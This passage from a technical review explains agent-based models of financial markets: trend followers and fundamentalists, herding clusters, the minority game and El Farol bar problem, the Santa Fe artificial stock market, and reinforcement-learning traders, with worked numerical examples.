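| Strong trend following | Add 130% of the last change to the last price | $59.20 |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Start halfway between the average and the last price, then add the last change | $57.00 |

Traders score the rules by their squared forecasting errors instead of profit, and an old error loses 30% of its weight each period. They switch between rules according to a logit formula, as in Brock and Hommes, but only a tenth of them reconsider in any period.

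With the same settings throughout, the model reproduced three patterns from the laboratory: steady convergence, lasting oscillations and oscillations that slowly died out. The early prices determined which pattern appeared. If they contain a clear trend, the strong trend rule forecasts well and gains users, who prolong the trend. At the turning point, however, the rule overshoots. The anchoring rule does better there because the long-run average restrains its forecast. This rule came to dominate the markets with lasting oscillations.

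This account of switching is more realistic than the two-rule model's, since real forecasters rarely all change their minds at once. But Anufriev and Hommes chose the rules with these experiments in mind, so fitting the experiments well is weaker evidence than successfully forecasting a new kind of market would be.

### Optimists, pessimists and bursts of volatility

Brock and Hommes model the market as the fractions of traders using each strategy. *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*, by Lux and Marchesi, instead simulates individual traders who change their minds one at a time and at random. Lux and Marchesi first published the model in 1999, and *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, a review that Lux co-wrote, gives its equations.

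The model has three groups of traders. Optimists and pessimists are both trend followers. Each optimist buys a fixed amount, and each pessimist sells the same amount. Fundamental traders buy or sell in proportion to the percentage gap between price and value.

A pessimist becomes an optimist at a rate proportional to e^U, and an optimist becomes a pessimist at a rate proportional to e^(−U), where

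U = a × (optimists − pessimists) / (all trend followers) + b × price trend.

The weights a and b set how much traders care about the majority's opinion and the latest price movement. Suppose a is 0.6, three-quarters of trend followers are optimists and the price is flat. Then U is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a given pessimist is e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely to convert as a given optimist. The majority therefore attracts more members even though the price hasn't moved.

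Traders also switch between trend following and fundamental trading, depending on which looks more profitable. An optimistic trend follower counts as profit the dividend plus the current rise in price, minus what other investments earn. A fundamental trader counts the gap between price and value, multiplied by a factor below 1 because the profit arrives only when the price returns to value, at an unknown time. With a factor of 0.75, a gap of 10% counts as 7.5%. The model accounts for the more distant future only through this discount. Traders also switch into larger groups at a higher rate.

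The price moves up or down in steps of 0.1%. Greater excess demand makes an upward step more likely, and greater excess supply does the same for a downward step. Each step changes the price trend and the gap between price and fundamental value, which affect the traders' next decisions. The program keeps a minimum number of traders in each group because a group with no members could never recruit again.

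When the price equals its fundamental value and optimists balance pessimists, there is no trend to follow and no gap to exploit. Neither strategy has an advantage, so the number of trend followers drifts at random. While that number is low, fundamental traders correct small disturbances. Above a critical number, the market becomes unstable. Trend followers amplify each other's orders, and the price swings wildly. Those swings open large gaps between price and value, which make fundamental trading attractive again. Trend followers then switch to fundamental trading, the market calms down, and their number returns to drifting at random.

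This cycle produces both fat tails and clustered volatility. Lux and Marchesi report a tail exponent of about 2.6, and *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* gives 2.64 for returns at every time step. With an exponent of 2.6, doubling the size of a large price move makes it about six times rarer. Cristelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 4 for real markets. The cubic law found in US shares has an exponent of 3, which makes a move of double the size eight times rarer.

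Lux and Marchesi drew the percentage changes in fundamental value from a normal distribution, each independent of the last, so the news in their model had neither fat tails nor clusters. The fat tails in the simulated returns must therefore come from the trading. The model does not show how much of the turbulence in a real market comes from extreme news.

It is less certain that volatility persists as long in the model as it does in real markets. Lux and Marchesi measured its persistence with an index that is 0.5 for a series without memory, and got about 0.85, which suggests that volatility fades very slowly. *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reran the model with 500 traders and the original settings, and found that the correlation between the sizes of price moves at different times decayed exponentially, losing a constant proportion of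 its strength in each interval. In real markets the decay appears to follow a power law and lasts much longer (Lux and Alfarano, 2016). The model is therefore a more convincing explanation of why volatility clusters than of how long the clusters last.

### Herds without trends

Cont and Bouchaud, in *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets*, obtained fat tails with a simpler model. Their traders have no memory, forecasts or idea of fundamental value. In each period, each trader randomly buys one share, sells one or does nothing, and the price moves in proportion to excess demand.

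If thousands of traders decide independently, their orders largely cancel out and returns are close to a normal distribution. Cont and Bouchaud therefore made some of them act together. They linked each pair of traders with probability c/N, where N is the number of traders, so that a trader has about c links on average. Traders who are connected, directly or through others, form a cluster that buys, sells or waits as one. A cluster could stand for the clients of a single fund manager or for people who share the same information.

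When c is well below 1, clusters are small. As c approaches 1, chains of links join up and a few clusters become very large. At c = 0.9, a typical trader belongs to a cluster of about ten, but some clusters are many times that size, and the price jumps when one of them trades. At c = 1 and above, a single cluster can contain a large part of the market, and Cont and Bouchaud interpret its orders as a crash or a boom.

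They measure the tails by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and between 2 and 50 for the daily returns of real assets:

excess kurtosis = (2c + 1) / [orders × (1 − c/2) × A × (1 − c)³]

"Orders" is the average number of active traders per period, and A is close to 1/2 when c is near 1. With c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders, the formula gives about 10. It also implies that tails are fatter when fewer people trade, which agrees with evidence that the shares of small companies have more extreme returns.

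The model fits the shape of the tails less well. Its tail exponent is 1.5 within a certain range, and beyond that range large moves become rare even faster. Cont and Bouchaud considered 1.5 close to the data of the time, but the later studies of US shares found about 3. A square-root price rule, like the one measured for orders in real markets, can fix this by doubling the exponent to 3. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* reports that simulations with a square-root rule, averaged over different densities of traders, gave exponents between about 2.9 and 4.

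The original model does not produce clustered volatility, because each period's orders are independent of the last period's. Later versions add it by making traders more active when prices rise. According to the review, economists remain uneasy about this line of work, partly because it starts from a known result in physics and then gives the quantities economic names. That is a reasonable complaint about the traders' behaviour, which the model hardly describes. The arithmetic of herding is still useful, because it shows that a market with thousands of participants can behave like one with far fewer if many of them place the same order.

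### Larger markets, calmer prices

A more serious problem for the Lux–Marchesi model is that its interesting behaviour disappears when there are many traders. Egenter, Lux and Stauffer found in 1999 that its fluctuations weaken as the number of traders grows and finally die out, leaving normally distributed returns. One might expect the opposite, because adding traders to the model also increases the total size of their orders.

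This is probably because the bursts depend on random drift in the fraction of trend followers. If 500 traders each chose a group by tossing a coin, the fraction would typically differ from 50% by 2.2 percentage points. With 50,000 traders, it would differ by only 0.22. Lux and Marchesi's traders influence each other, so the fraction drifts more than this, but it still drifts less in a larger market and seldom reaches the critical level.

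Other models have similar trouble. In one by Levy, Levy and Solomon, investors remember a fixed number of past returns and expect each to recur with equal probability. When a very good return enters their memory, they buy shares and push the price up, and when that return drops out of memory, the boom can easily collapse. Levy and Solomon reported chaotic prices in a market of 100 investors, divided into three groups with memories of 10, 141 and 256 periods. Hellthaler reran the model with 1,000 investors and got regular cycles.

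In *SABCEMM*, a paper about simulation software, Trimborn, Otte and colleagues (2018) regard such results as numerical artefacts and recommend simulating very large populations. Their program can run some market models with several million traders on a laptop.

*Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* offers one defence of the small models. It suggests that a few hundred professional speculators, not millions of households, cause most price movements, so an infinite market may be the wrong standard. This is plausible, but modellers must then measure how many decision-makers are independent. Ten thousand accounts that follow one manager would count as one decision-maker, and a market with many independent speculators should be calm.

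Another reply is that a modeller can compensate for the number of traders by adjusting the model's parameters. *Minimal Agent Based Model For The Origin And Self-Organization Of Stylized Facts* (2008) presents a simple market of fundamental traders and chartists, in which the alternation between calm and turbulence again disappears when the population becomes very large. But according to its companion paper, *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008), suitable parameters can produce the stylised facts for any number of traders. This answers the narrow objection but raises a new one, because someone has to choose the parameters to match the population.

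Cristelli and colleagues prefer to let the number of active traders change. They argue that a good model should move towards the turbulent state by itself. For example, if speculators leave when prices barely move and join when prices swing, a market with too many traders to fluctuate will shrink until it fluctuates again.

The objection doesn't apply to every model in which trend followers cause bubbles. Brock and Hommes derived their logit fractions for an infinite number of traders, and the bubbles in their model come from traders' systematic response to profits, which does not average out. So a large market can be unstable, but random changes of mind alone don't make it unstable.

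### Tuning and free parameters

Cont and Bouchaud's model needs a c slightly below 1, a choice they concede may seem arbitrary. They reply that a range of values will do, but the range is narrow because the factor (1 − c)³ dominates the formula. With 1,000 orders, raising c from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the excess kurtosis from about 10 to more than 80, and lowering c to 0.8 reduces the kurtosis to about 1. Nothing in the model keeps c within this range. Cont and Bouchaud suggest that price movements might affect how traders form groups, so that a giant cluster would break up soon after it appeared, but they leave this for later work.

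The two-rule version of Brock and Hommes also works only for a narrow range of trend-following coefficients. With an interest rate of 10%, trend followers can't destabilise the price if their coefficient is below 1.1, and above 1.21 the price may grow without limit. The example's coefficient of 1.2 is just inside this range. As a remedy, Hommes and Wagener mention making trend followers more cautious as the price moves further from fundamental value. The price then stays within bounds and can still cycle. The critical β is also hard to compare with anything in a real market, because it depends on the cost of research. Doubling that cost halves the critical β to 1.2.

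In Lux and Marchesi's model, the number of trend followers rises and falls on its own, so the modeller doesn't have to tune it. But the model has about a dozen other parameters, including the speeds at which traders reconsider, their sensitivity to opinion, trend and profit, and the strength of their orders. One of the review's authors calls it "terribly complicated". Ghoulmié objects that it is often unclear which ingredient of such models produces the stylised facts, so he kept his own threshold traders simple.

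One way to find out which parts of a model matter is to remove them until the effect disappears. *Econophysics* (2009) recounts that later work reduced the Lux–Marchesi model to four essentials: fundamental trading, trend following, herding and traders' attention to the price. Fat tails may require even less, since *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* reports them, along with clustered volatility, in a simulation with a single agent who switches at random between fundamental trading and trend following.

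Published results are also hard to reproduce. Trimborn and colleagues blame the difficulty they had on the models' sensitivity to parameters and dependence on random numbers, and on papers that leave out details such as the starting values. They published their own code so that others could repeat their simulations.

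## The minority game: what happens when traders with short memories crowd together

A trend follower does well as long as other traders keep joining the trend. In other situations people do better by avoiding the crowd, for example when they choose a road or a time to visit a popular restaurant. The economist Brian Arthur described such a case in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week 100 people decide, without talking to each other, whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people come, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. They know only how many people came in earlier weeks.

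No forecast can be right if everybody uses it, because all 100 people would fill the bar if they expected a quiet evening and leave it empty if they expected a crowd. Arthur therefore supposed that people rely on rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". In his simulations, each person held a few of these rules, chosen at random, and acted on whichever had been most accurate.

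Average attendance always settled at 60. If 70% of people's rules predicted a crowd for a while, only 30 people would come. People would then favour rules that predict about 30, and those rules would bring them back. Arthur doubted that cleverer rules would change the result. But attendance can average 60 and still involve a lot of waste, since a bar with 30 visitors one week and 90 the next has the same average. Later work concentrated on the size of the swings.

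### The rules, and four rounds by hand

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to what they called a minority game. An odd number of players, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. The players know only which side won each of the last m rounds.

A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history of m rounds. With m = 3 there are 2³ = 8 histories, so a table has eight rows, and there are 2⁸ = 256 different tables. Each player receives a few tables at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, a player gives a point to each of its strategies that would have chosen the winning side, including any it did not use. It then plays the strategy with the most points.

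In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues treat the game as a toy market in which everyone must buy or sell one unit per round. The price is high when buyers outnumber sellers and low when sellers outnumber buyers, so the smaller group wins.

Suppose five traders play with m = 1. There are only four possible strategies: always buy, always sell, "repeat" (choose the side that won last time) and "switch" (choose the side that lost). Each trader has two strategies and starts with the first one listed. When the two are tied, it keeps the one it used last. The game starts as if sellers had won the previous round.

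| Trader | Strategies | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat, always buy | sell | sell | buy | buy |
| 2 | Switch, repeat | buy | sell | buy | buy |
| 3 | Always buy, always sell | buy | sell | sell | buy |
| 4 | Switch, always buy | buy | buy | sell | buy |
| 5 | Always sell, switch | sell | sell | sell | sell |
| Winners | | 2 sellers | 1 buyer | 2 buyers | 1 seller |

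Sellers win round 1, which gives a point to "repeat" and "always sell". Four of the five traders hold one of those strategies, so they all sell in round 2 and lose to the only buyer. That round gives a point to the other two strategies, so all four strategies are tied again. The traders split three to two in round 3, and round 4 is lopsided again.

These traders look only one round ahead, and they ignore their own effect on the result. After round 1, trader 2 credits "repeat" with a win because following it would have meant selling. But if trader 2 had sold, there would have been three sellers and the buyers would have won.

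### From worse than coin-tossing to better

The usual measure of waste is σ²/N, where N is the number of players and σ is the standard deviation of the number on one side. If every player chooses by tossing a coin, σ²/N is 0.25. With 101 players, the number on one side then typically differs from an even split by about five.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated games with 11 to 1,001 players, each with two strategies. They found that σ²/N depends almost entirely on 2^m / N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players.

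When this ratio is small, the game is in its crowded phase, and the swings are much larger than those from coin-tossing. They also grow in proportion to N, so four times as many players produce swings four times as large, while the swings from coin-tossing would only double. As the ratio rises, σ²/N falls below 0.25 and reaches a minimum. It then climbs slowly back towards 0.25, because the tables are so long that the players' choices are almost independent of each other.

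Savit and colleagues put the minimum at a ratio of about 0.5. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* later gave 0.3374 for the point where the phases meet. With 101 players, that ratio corresponds to about 34 histories, and since 2⁵ = 32, the best memory should be about m = 5. In the simulations with 101 players, the minimum was at m = 6, though the players already beat coin-tossing at m = 5. The theory is for very large populations, and m must be a whole number, so a difference of one is not very surprising.

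More strategies per player make crowding worse. According to a formula in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, each extra strategy per player raises the critical ratio by 0.5. With four strategies, the critical ratio is about 1.34, and 101 players would need m = 7 to get close to it. Challet and Zhang had already seen this effect in games with 1,001 players and m = 5, where players did worse on average as their number of strategies rose from two to nine.

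The crowded market is efficient in the sense that players cannot predict the winning side from the rounds they remember. With 101 players and m = 4, Savit and colleagues found that both sides were equally likely to win after any four-round history, and in this phase no player won more than half the time in the long run. Five-round histories helped predict the winning side, but the players couldn't remember that far back. So prices that traders cannot predict are not evidence that the traders are coordinating well. Challet and Marsili showed in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that beyond the critical ratio, one side wins more often than the other after a given history, and some players can profit from this.

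### Crowding without imitation

Traders in the minority game form herds without seeing what any other trader does, whereas Cont and Bouchaud had to link their traders together to make them herd.

Suppose a particular history comes up for the first time in a large market. About half the traders buy, and the buyers happen to win. Every strategy that responds to this history with "buy" gains a point. When the history comes up again, a trader whose two strategies were otherwise tied will buy if either is a "buy" strategy. Only traders with two "sell" strategies, a quarter of the market, still sell. The other 75% buy and lose. The "sell" strategies then gain a point, which levels the scores, so the third occurrence is close to an even split. Savit and colleagues found this alternation for every history in the crowded phase.

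The traders act alike because they react to the same record with strategies that overlap. With m = 3 there are 256 possible strategies, but a set in which every pair disagrees on at least half the histories can contain at most 16. A market of 101 traders holds 202 strategies, so many traders have near-copies of each other's. A longer memory helps because it makes room for more strategies that really differ and spreads each strategy's score over more histories, so that one extra point makes fewer traders switch strategies.

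Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they sometimes gave the copy one new strategy, the swings shrank over time. With only exact copies, the whole population eventually descended from one successful player and the waste was enormous. A strategy that does well in a mixed population can therefore do very badly once every player has it.

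### What the game leaves out

The toy market has only two prices. Traders never run out of money, and one who always loses has as much influence as one who always wins.

The minority rule is a doubtful description of trading. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Evolutionary Games* notes that in real markets a few traders often start a trend, the majority follow, and the first few profit if they get out in time. A buyer wants to be in the minority when buying, but wants a majority to buy afterwards. Each round of the game is settled at once, so later purchases cannot affect the buyer's payoff.

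The basic game also requires everyone to trade in every round. In "grand-canonical" versions, named after the physics of systems whose number of particles can change, players may abstain, typically when none of their strategies has been doing well. The number of active traders then varies, as Cristelli and colleagues think it should in a good model, and the stylised facts can reappear.

Ghoulmié (2013), in *Strategic updating of threshold response in an agent-based market model*, adds a minority rule to his earlier model, in which traders act only on news that exceeds a personal threshold. The 1,500 traders now believe that trading is unprofitable when too many others trade. If more than 2% of them trade on a given day, the active traders count as losers, and if fewer than 2% trade, the inactive traders do. Each loser then has a 1.5% chance of resetting its threshold in proportion to that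 day's activity.

Because so few traders adjust on any one day, a busy market tends to stay busy. Over 10,000 simulated days, volatility came in clusters lasting weeks to months, while the direction of returns was unpredictable. Returns had an excess kurtosis of about 5.5, but their tails thinned out roughly exponentially, faster than the power law in real share returns. These traders buy or sell according to the news, and the minority rule affects only whether they trade. The model is therefore better evidence for the importance of abstaining than for the minority rule.

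### Players that learn

Q-learners do much better in the game than players with fixed tables. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, mixed the two kinds in a population of 301 with m = 3. The ratio is 8/301, or about 0.027, so a population of only fixed-table players would be deep in the crowded phase. A population of only Q-learners did better than players choosing at random. Most of the Q-learners split into two equal groups, one nearly always choosing one side and the other the opposite side.

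Adding fixed-table players at first reduced the swings further, because some Q-learners learned to back whichever side had won several times running, which offset the fixed-table players' choices. Once fixed-table players made up more than about 73% of the population, the swings grew abruptly. The Q-learners who backed recent winners earned less than the other players, although they made the market work better.

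These Q-learners had a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten rounds, but always choosing the same side takes no foresight. Their advantage probably comes from being able to correct their response to one history without changing the others, while the other players must use or reject a whole table. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar success in El Farol, where Q-learners that were given the last attendance figure reached optimal coordination.

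Language models have done worse. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 small El Farol games with three or four agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents knew the bar's capacity and saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. An agent won if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the bar was overcrowded. With four agents and room for two, smaller models overcrowded the bar in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, compared with an expected 31.25% if each agent had decided by coin toss.

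Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. The coin-toss benchmark is also questionable, because they told the agents to win as often as possible rather than to avoid overcrowding. An agent who goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and an agent who stays wins only if all three go. These chances are equal when every agent goes 65% of the time, which overcrowds the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that rate of overcrowding, so only the larger models' result looks like a failure by the game's scoring.

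Payoffs can further encourage overcrowding. In the El Farol game of *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent earns 10 in an uncrowded bar, 1 at home and −2 in a crowded bar. Going has a higher expected payoff than staying home whenever the chance of finding room is above 25%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents crowd together because they reason alike. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of attendance is

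N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where p is each agent's probability of going. The formula is right, but their data fit a simpler explanation, which is that the agents went too often. In games with three agents and room for one, three "optimists" overcrowded the bar in 89% of rounds, yet their choices were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents who each went 80% of the time would do the same.

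Correlation matters far more in large groups. With ρ = 0.05, the bracketed term, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, is only 1.15 for four agents but 51 for 1,001. Games with so few agents therefore cannot rule out severe crowding among thousands of investors who use the same few AI models.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven very small language models that shared a resource with a capacity of one to six. The models only predicted the next number in the record of past demand, and a program turned each prediction into a chance of requesting access. With a capacity of one, the most elaborate version, with varied models, learning and group formation, overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Overload in this version was close to zero once capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents.

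Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when the resource is scarce. But the simplest agents, which did best under scarcity, chose at random whether to use the resource, with a probability he had set to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With a capacity of one, they would overload the resource in about 26% of rounds. Because he had tuned them to a capacity that the other agents did not know, the comparison is weak evidence about whether intelligence hurts.

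Language models did better in a game where they could talk and change their minds. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle, which became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents had no assigned goal and could send messages to others nearby. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above 12. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside who chose to stay put at a given step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. These agents could leave after finding the bar crowded, whereas Arthur's bar-goers had to decide before they knew who else was coming.

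## Traders that learn their own rules: the Santa Fe market and its successors

Traders in the Santa Fe artificial stock market discard bad forecasting rules and make new ones. Players in the minority game, by contrast, keep the same strategies throughout, and traders in the Brock–Hommes model switch between rules that a modeller wrote. Brian Arthur, who devised the El Farol problem, and John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, began the project at the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1980s. Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, traces it to a disagreement over whether artificially intelligent traders would quickly learn the rational-expectations solution. The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent expected that they would, and Arthur and Holland did not.

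### Competing forecasts

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes a market of 25 traders, who can each hold a safe bond or a share. The share's dividend varies randomly but slowly, with 95% of any deviation from its average carrying over to the next period. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. A rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a formula that predicts the next period's price plus dividend.

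The conditions refer to 12 yes-or-no facts about the market. Six compare the price with a rough fundamental value, the dividend divided by the interest rate. Four show whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods, which a trend follower would use. The last two never change and serve as controls. For each fact, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it.

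For example, a rule might apply when the price is above its 10-period average but below fundamental value, and forecast 0.96 × (price + dividend) + 6. With a price of $80, a dividend of $10 and an interest rate of 10%, fundamental value is $100. If the price is also above its 10-period average, the rule applies and forecasts 0.96 × 90 + 6 = $92.40.

Several rules usually apply at once, and the trader relies on those that have recently been most accurate. After each period, the program updates the error score of every rule that applied:

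new score = (74/75) × old score + (1/75) × (forecasting error)²

If a rule with a score of 4 misses by $5, its score rises to 4.28. Traders also use the score as their estimate of risk, so those with accurate rules place larger orders. Each trader calculates how many shares it wants using the same formula as in the Brock–Hommes model, and the program finds the price at which total demand equals the 25 shares that exist. Traders look only one period ahead, though some of their rules use 500 periods of past prices.

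From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaces a trader's 20 worst rules. It picks a parent by drawing two of the remaining rules at random and keeping the better one. To make each new rule, it either copies one parent with random changes (mutations) or combines two parents. Rules are better if they have lower error scores, with a small penalty for each fact a condition uses, so useless conditions should disappear. Traders never see each other's rules.

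Under rational expectations, every condition would be useless. If the dividend is $1 above average now, traders expect it to be 95 cents above average next period, about 90 cents the period after, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, these extra dividends are worth 0.95 / (1.10 − 0.95) = $6.33 today. The price therefore depends only on the current dividend, and the best forecast is always 0.95 × (price + dividend) plus a constant, so checking the trend doesn't improve it.

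### Slow and fast learning

Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, for 250,000 periods per run. Traders revised their rules every 1,000 periods on average in the slow version and every 250 in the fast one.

When traders revised their rules slowly, the price quickly converged to the risk-adjusted rational-expectations value. Trading volume was low, and traders stopped using conditions based on past prices. When they revised their rules quickly, the price looked similar at first sight but had small, temporary bubbles and crashes. Volume was about three times as high, and excess kurtosis was 0.34 instead of 0.01. Volatility and volume were persistent, as they are for IBM shares. Conditions based on past prices spread until about period 150,000 and then stayed in use.

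Arthur and colleagues attribute this to rules that reinforce each other. If many traders happen to have rules that predict a rise whenever the price is above its recent average, their purchases push the price up and make the rules accurate. When traders revise their rules slowly, few have such rules at any one time, and the other traders set a price that makes those rules inaccurate. In some early experiments, the researchers saved successful traders and put them back into the market much later. These traders did worse than average, so no fixed set of rules stayed good.

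In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau used the same market to argue that traders face a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader earned more by using rules based on past prices, whatever the others did, but all would have earned more if nobody had used such rules.

Blake LeBaron, one of the builders, is more cautious in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* (LeBaron, 2002), pointing out that the effects have the right direction but are too small. An excess kurtosis of about 0.3 is far below that of real daily returns, and fast learning barely raised overall volatility. A period in the model also has no defined length, so nobody can say whether real traders revise their rules at the slow speed or the fast one. LeBaron calls this sensitivity to a little-known parameter a possible Achilles heel of evolutionary models of finance. He stopped working on the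 market in 1997 and built another one around memory length, in which traders who use only recent data amplify volatility and are hard for evolution to remove.

### A bias in the mutations

Ehrentreich found a more specific problem, that mutation tended to make rules use more facts. When a mutation hit a fact, two times out of three it made the rule stop using that fact if the rule had used it, or start using it if the rule had ignored it. Rules ignore far more facts than they use, so these changes did not cancel out as the designers had expected.

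Suppose a trader's rules have 1,000 positions, of which 50 are in use, and mutation hits 3% of all positions. On average, it hits 1.5 used positions and takes one out of use, and it hits 28.5 ignored positions and brings 19 into use. Mutation alone would eventually bring half of all positions into use. Selection kept the actual share far lower, but traders who revised their rules more often had more mutations and so ended up with more conditions, whether or not those conditions helped them forecast.

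Ehrentreich changed the probabilities so that mutation left the average number of used positions unchanged. Traders then stopped using conditions in the long run at every learning speed. He also showed that they could still learn useful conditions. When he made the dividend follow a regular cycle, they used conditions and forecast better.

The table compares price behaviour in the two versions. The clustering column gives the share of 25 runs in which a statistical test detected clustered volatility.

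| Version | Periods between revisions | Excess kurtosis | Clustering detected | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.07 | 44% | 0.36 |
| Original | 250 | 0.32 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Corrected | 1,000 | 0.00 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Corrected | 250 | 0.00 | 40% | 0.27 |
| Corrected | 20 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.88 |
| Corrected | 1 | 9.05 | 100% | 1.36 |

Learning speed still matters, but much less over the range that Arthur and colleagues studied. Very fat tails appear only when traders revise their rules every period. At that speed, successive forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.49, whereas real returns are almost uncorrelated, so this market isn't realistic either.

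The corrected version does not fully support Marimon and Sargent. The penalty pushes traders to drop conditions, and once a trader has dropped them all, the new mutation cannot bring any back. When Ehrentreich removed the penalty, some traders ended up using every fact and others none, apparently by chance. This suggests that conditions made little difference to forecasts and that traders dropped them because of the small penalty. *Agent-Based Modeling*, a later book on this market, concludes that when selection is weak, evolution can't guarantee that only the fittest trading rules survive. Technical trading could therefore persist without being profitable.

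The prisoner's dilemma finding did not hold up well. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found that traders with access to rules based on past prices earned slightly more only before the market settled.

### From rules to rewards

Santa Fe traders choose their own conditions, but only from 12 facts, and their forecasts must be linear formulas. Reinforcement learning places fewer limits on what agents can learn. The modeller specifies what an agent observes, what it can do and what earns a reward, and training produces a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

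*Stock price formation* (Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2019) was an intermediate step. Each of its 500 traders learned how to forecast by choosing between trend following, averaging and a return to the mean. Each also learned, separately, when to buy and sell. A trader held its positions for between one week and six months, then learned from the result. The best-performing tenth of traders tended to rely on fundamental value, and the worst tenth on past prices. At higher learning rates, crashes were much more frequent, while volatility stayed fairly stable. The learning rate here measures how strongly each result changes a trader's policy, so it isn't directly comparable with the Santa Fe revision interval.

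In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) identify a drawback of letting agents learn without constraints. An agent that keeps improving its reward approaches the best response to the other agents. If every agent reaches its best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and the modeller has used a lot of computation to reproduce the rational agents that agent-based models were meant to replace.

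In one of their test cases, two retailers each need 50 units from a supplier who has only 90. Each retailer can request up to 100 units, and the supplier divides the 90 in proportion to the requests. If one retailer asks for 70, the other should ask for about 88, because 90 × 88 / 158 is about 50. The first retailer should then ask for more than 88, and so on until both ask for 100 and get 45. Ordinary reinforcement learning found this equilibrium. Students who played the game for money-like payoffs most often asked for 60 to 80.

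### A cost for departing from habit

Evans and Ganesh limit their agents by giving each one a habit, q, which is a probability for every action before any deliberation. The agent then maximises

expected sum over time of (discount factor)ᵗ × (reward − λ × processing cost),

where the processing cost measures how far the policy π departs from the habit:

processing cost = sum over actions of π × ln(π / q)

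If λ is zero, the agent is an unlimited optimiser. If λ is very large, it follows its habit.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 2, action B gives a reward of 1, and the agent's habit is to choose each half the time. With λ = 1, choosing A every time yields 2 − ln 2 = 1.31 after the processing penalty. Following the habit incurs no penalty and yields 1.5. The best policy chooses A 73% of the time. Its average reward is 1.73 and its processing penalty is 0.11, which leaves 1.62. With λ = 0.1 the agent nearly always chooses A, and with λ = 10 it chooses A only 52% of the time. For a single decision with an even habit, the best policy is the logit rule from the Brock–Hommes model, with β = 1/λ.

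Agents need to train against limited opponents to learn how to respond to them. Training perfect optimisers and adding random errors afterwards would be simpler, but those agents would have learned to play against other perfect optimisers. A retailer trained that way asks for 100 even when its rival asks for 70, and ends up with more than it can sell.

Evans and Ganesh train one neural network for all the agents, a method called shared-policy training. Training a separate policy for each agent would be slow, and the modeller would have to find a λ for each. The network takes an agent's λ, habit and observations as inputs, so it can act as a careful agent or a careless one. The program draws each λ from a normal distribution, so the modeller has to set only a mean and a spread, even with 100 agents.

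They chose these two numbers by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair that best matched half the data from a laboratory experiment with people. They tested that pair on the other half and repeated the procedure with different splits. The table gives the prediction errors on the test data.

| Experiment | Rational theory | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Limited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
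| Two retailers sharing a supply | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two producers choosing output | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three producers choosing output | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Producers forecasting a price | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the output games, theory predicts 20 units per producer with two producers and 15 with three. People chose those numbers more often than any other, but no more than a fifth of the time. In the forecasting experiment, actual prices averaged close to the rational price but varied much more, and the limited agents reproduced the extra variation. The best fit always included some processing cost and some differences between agents.

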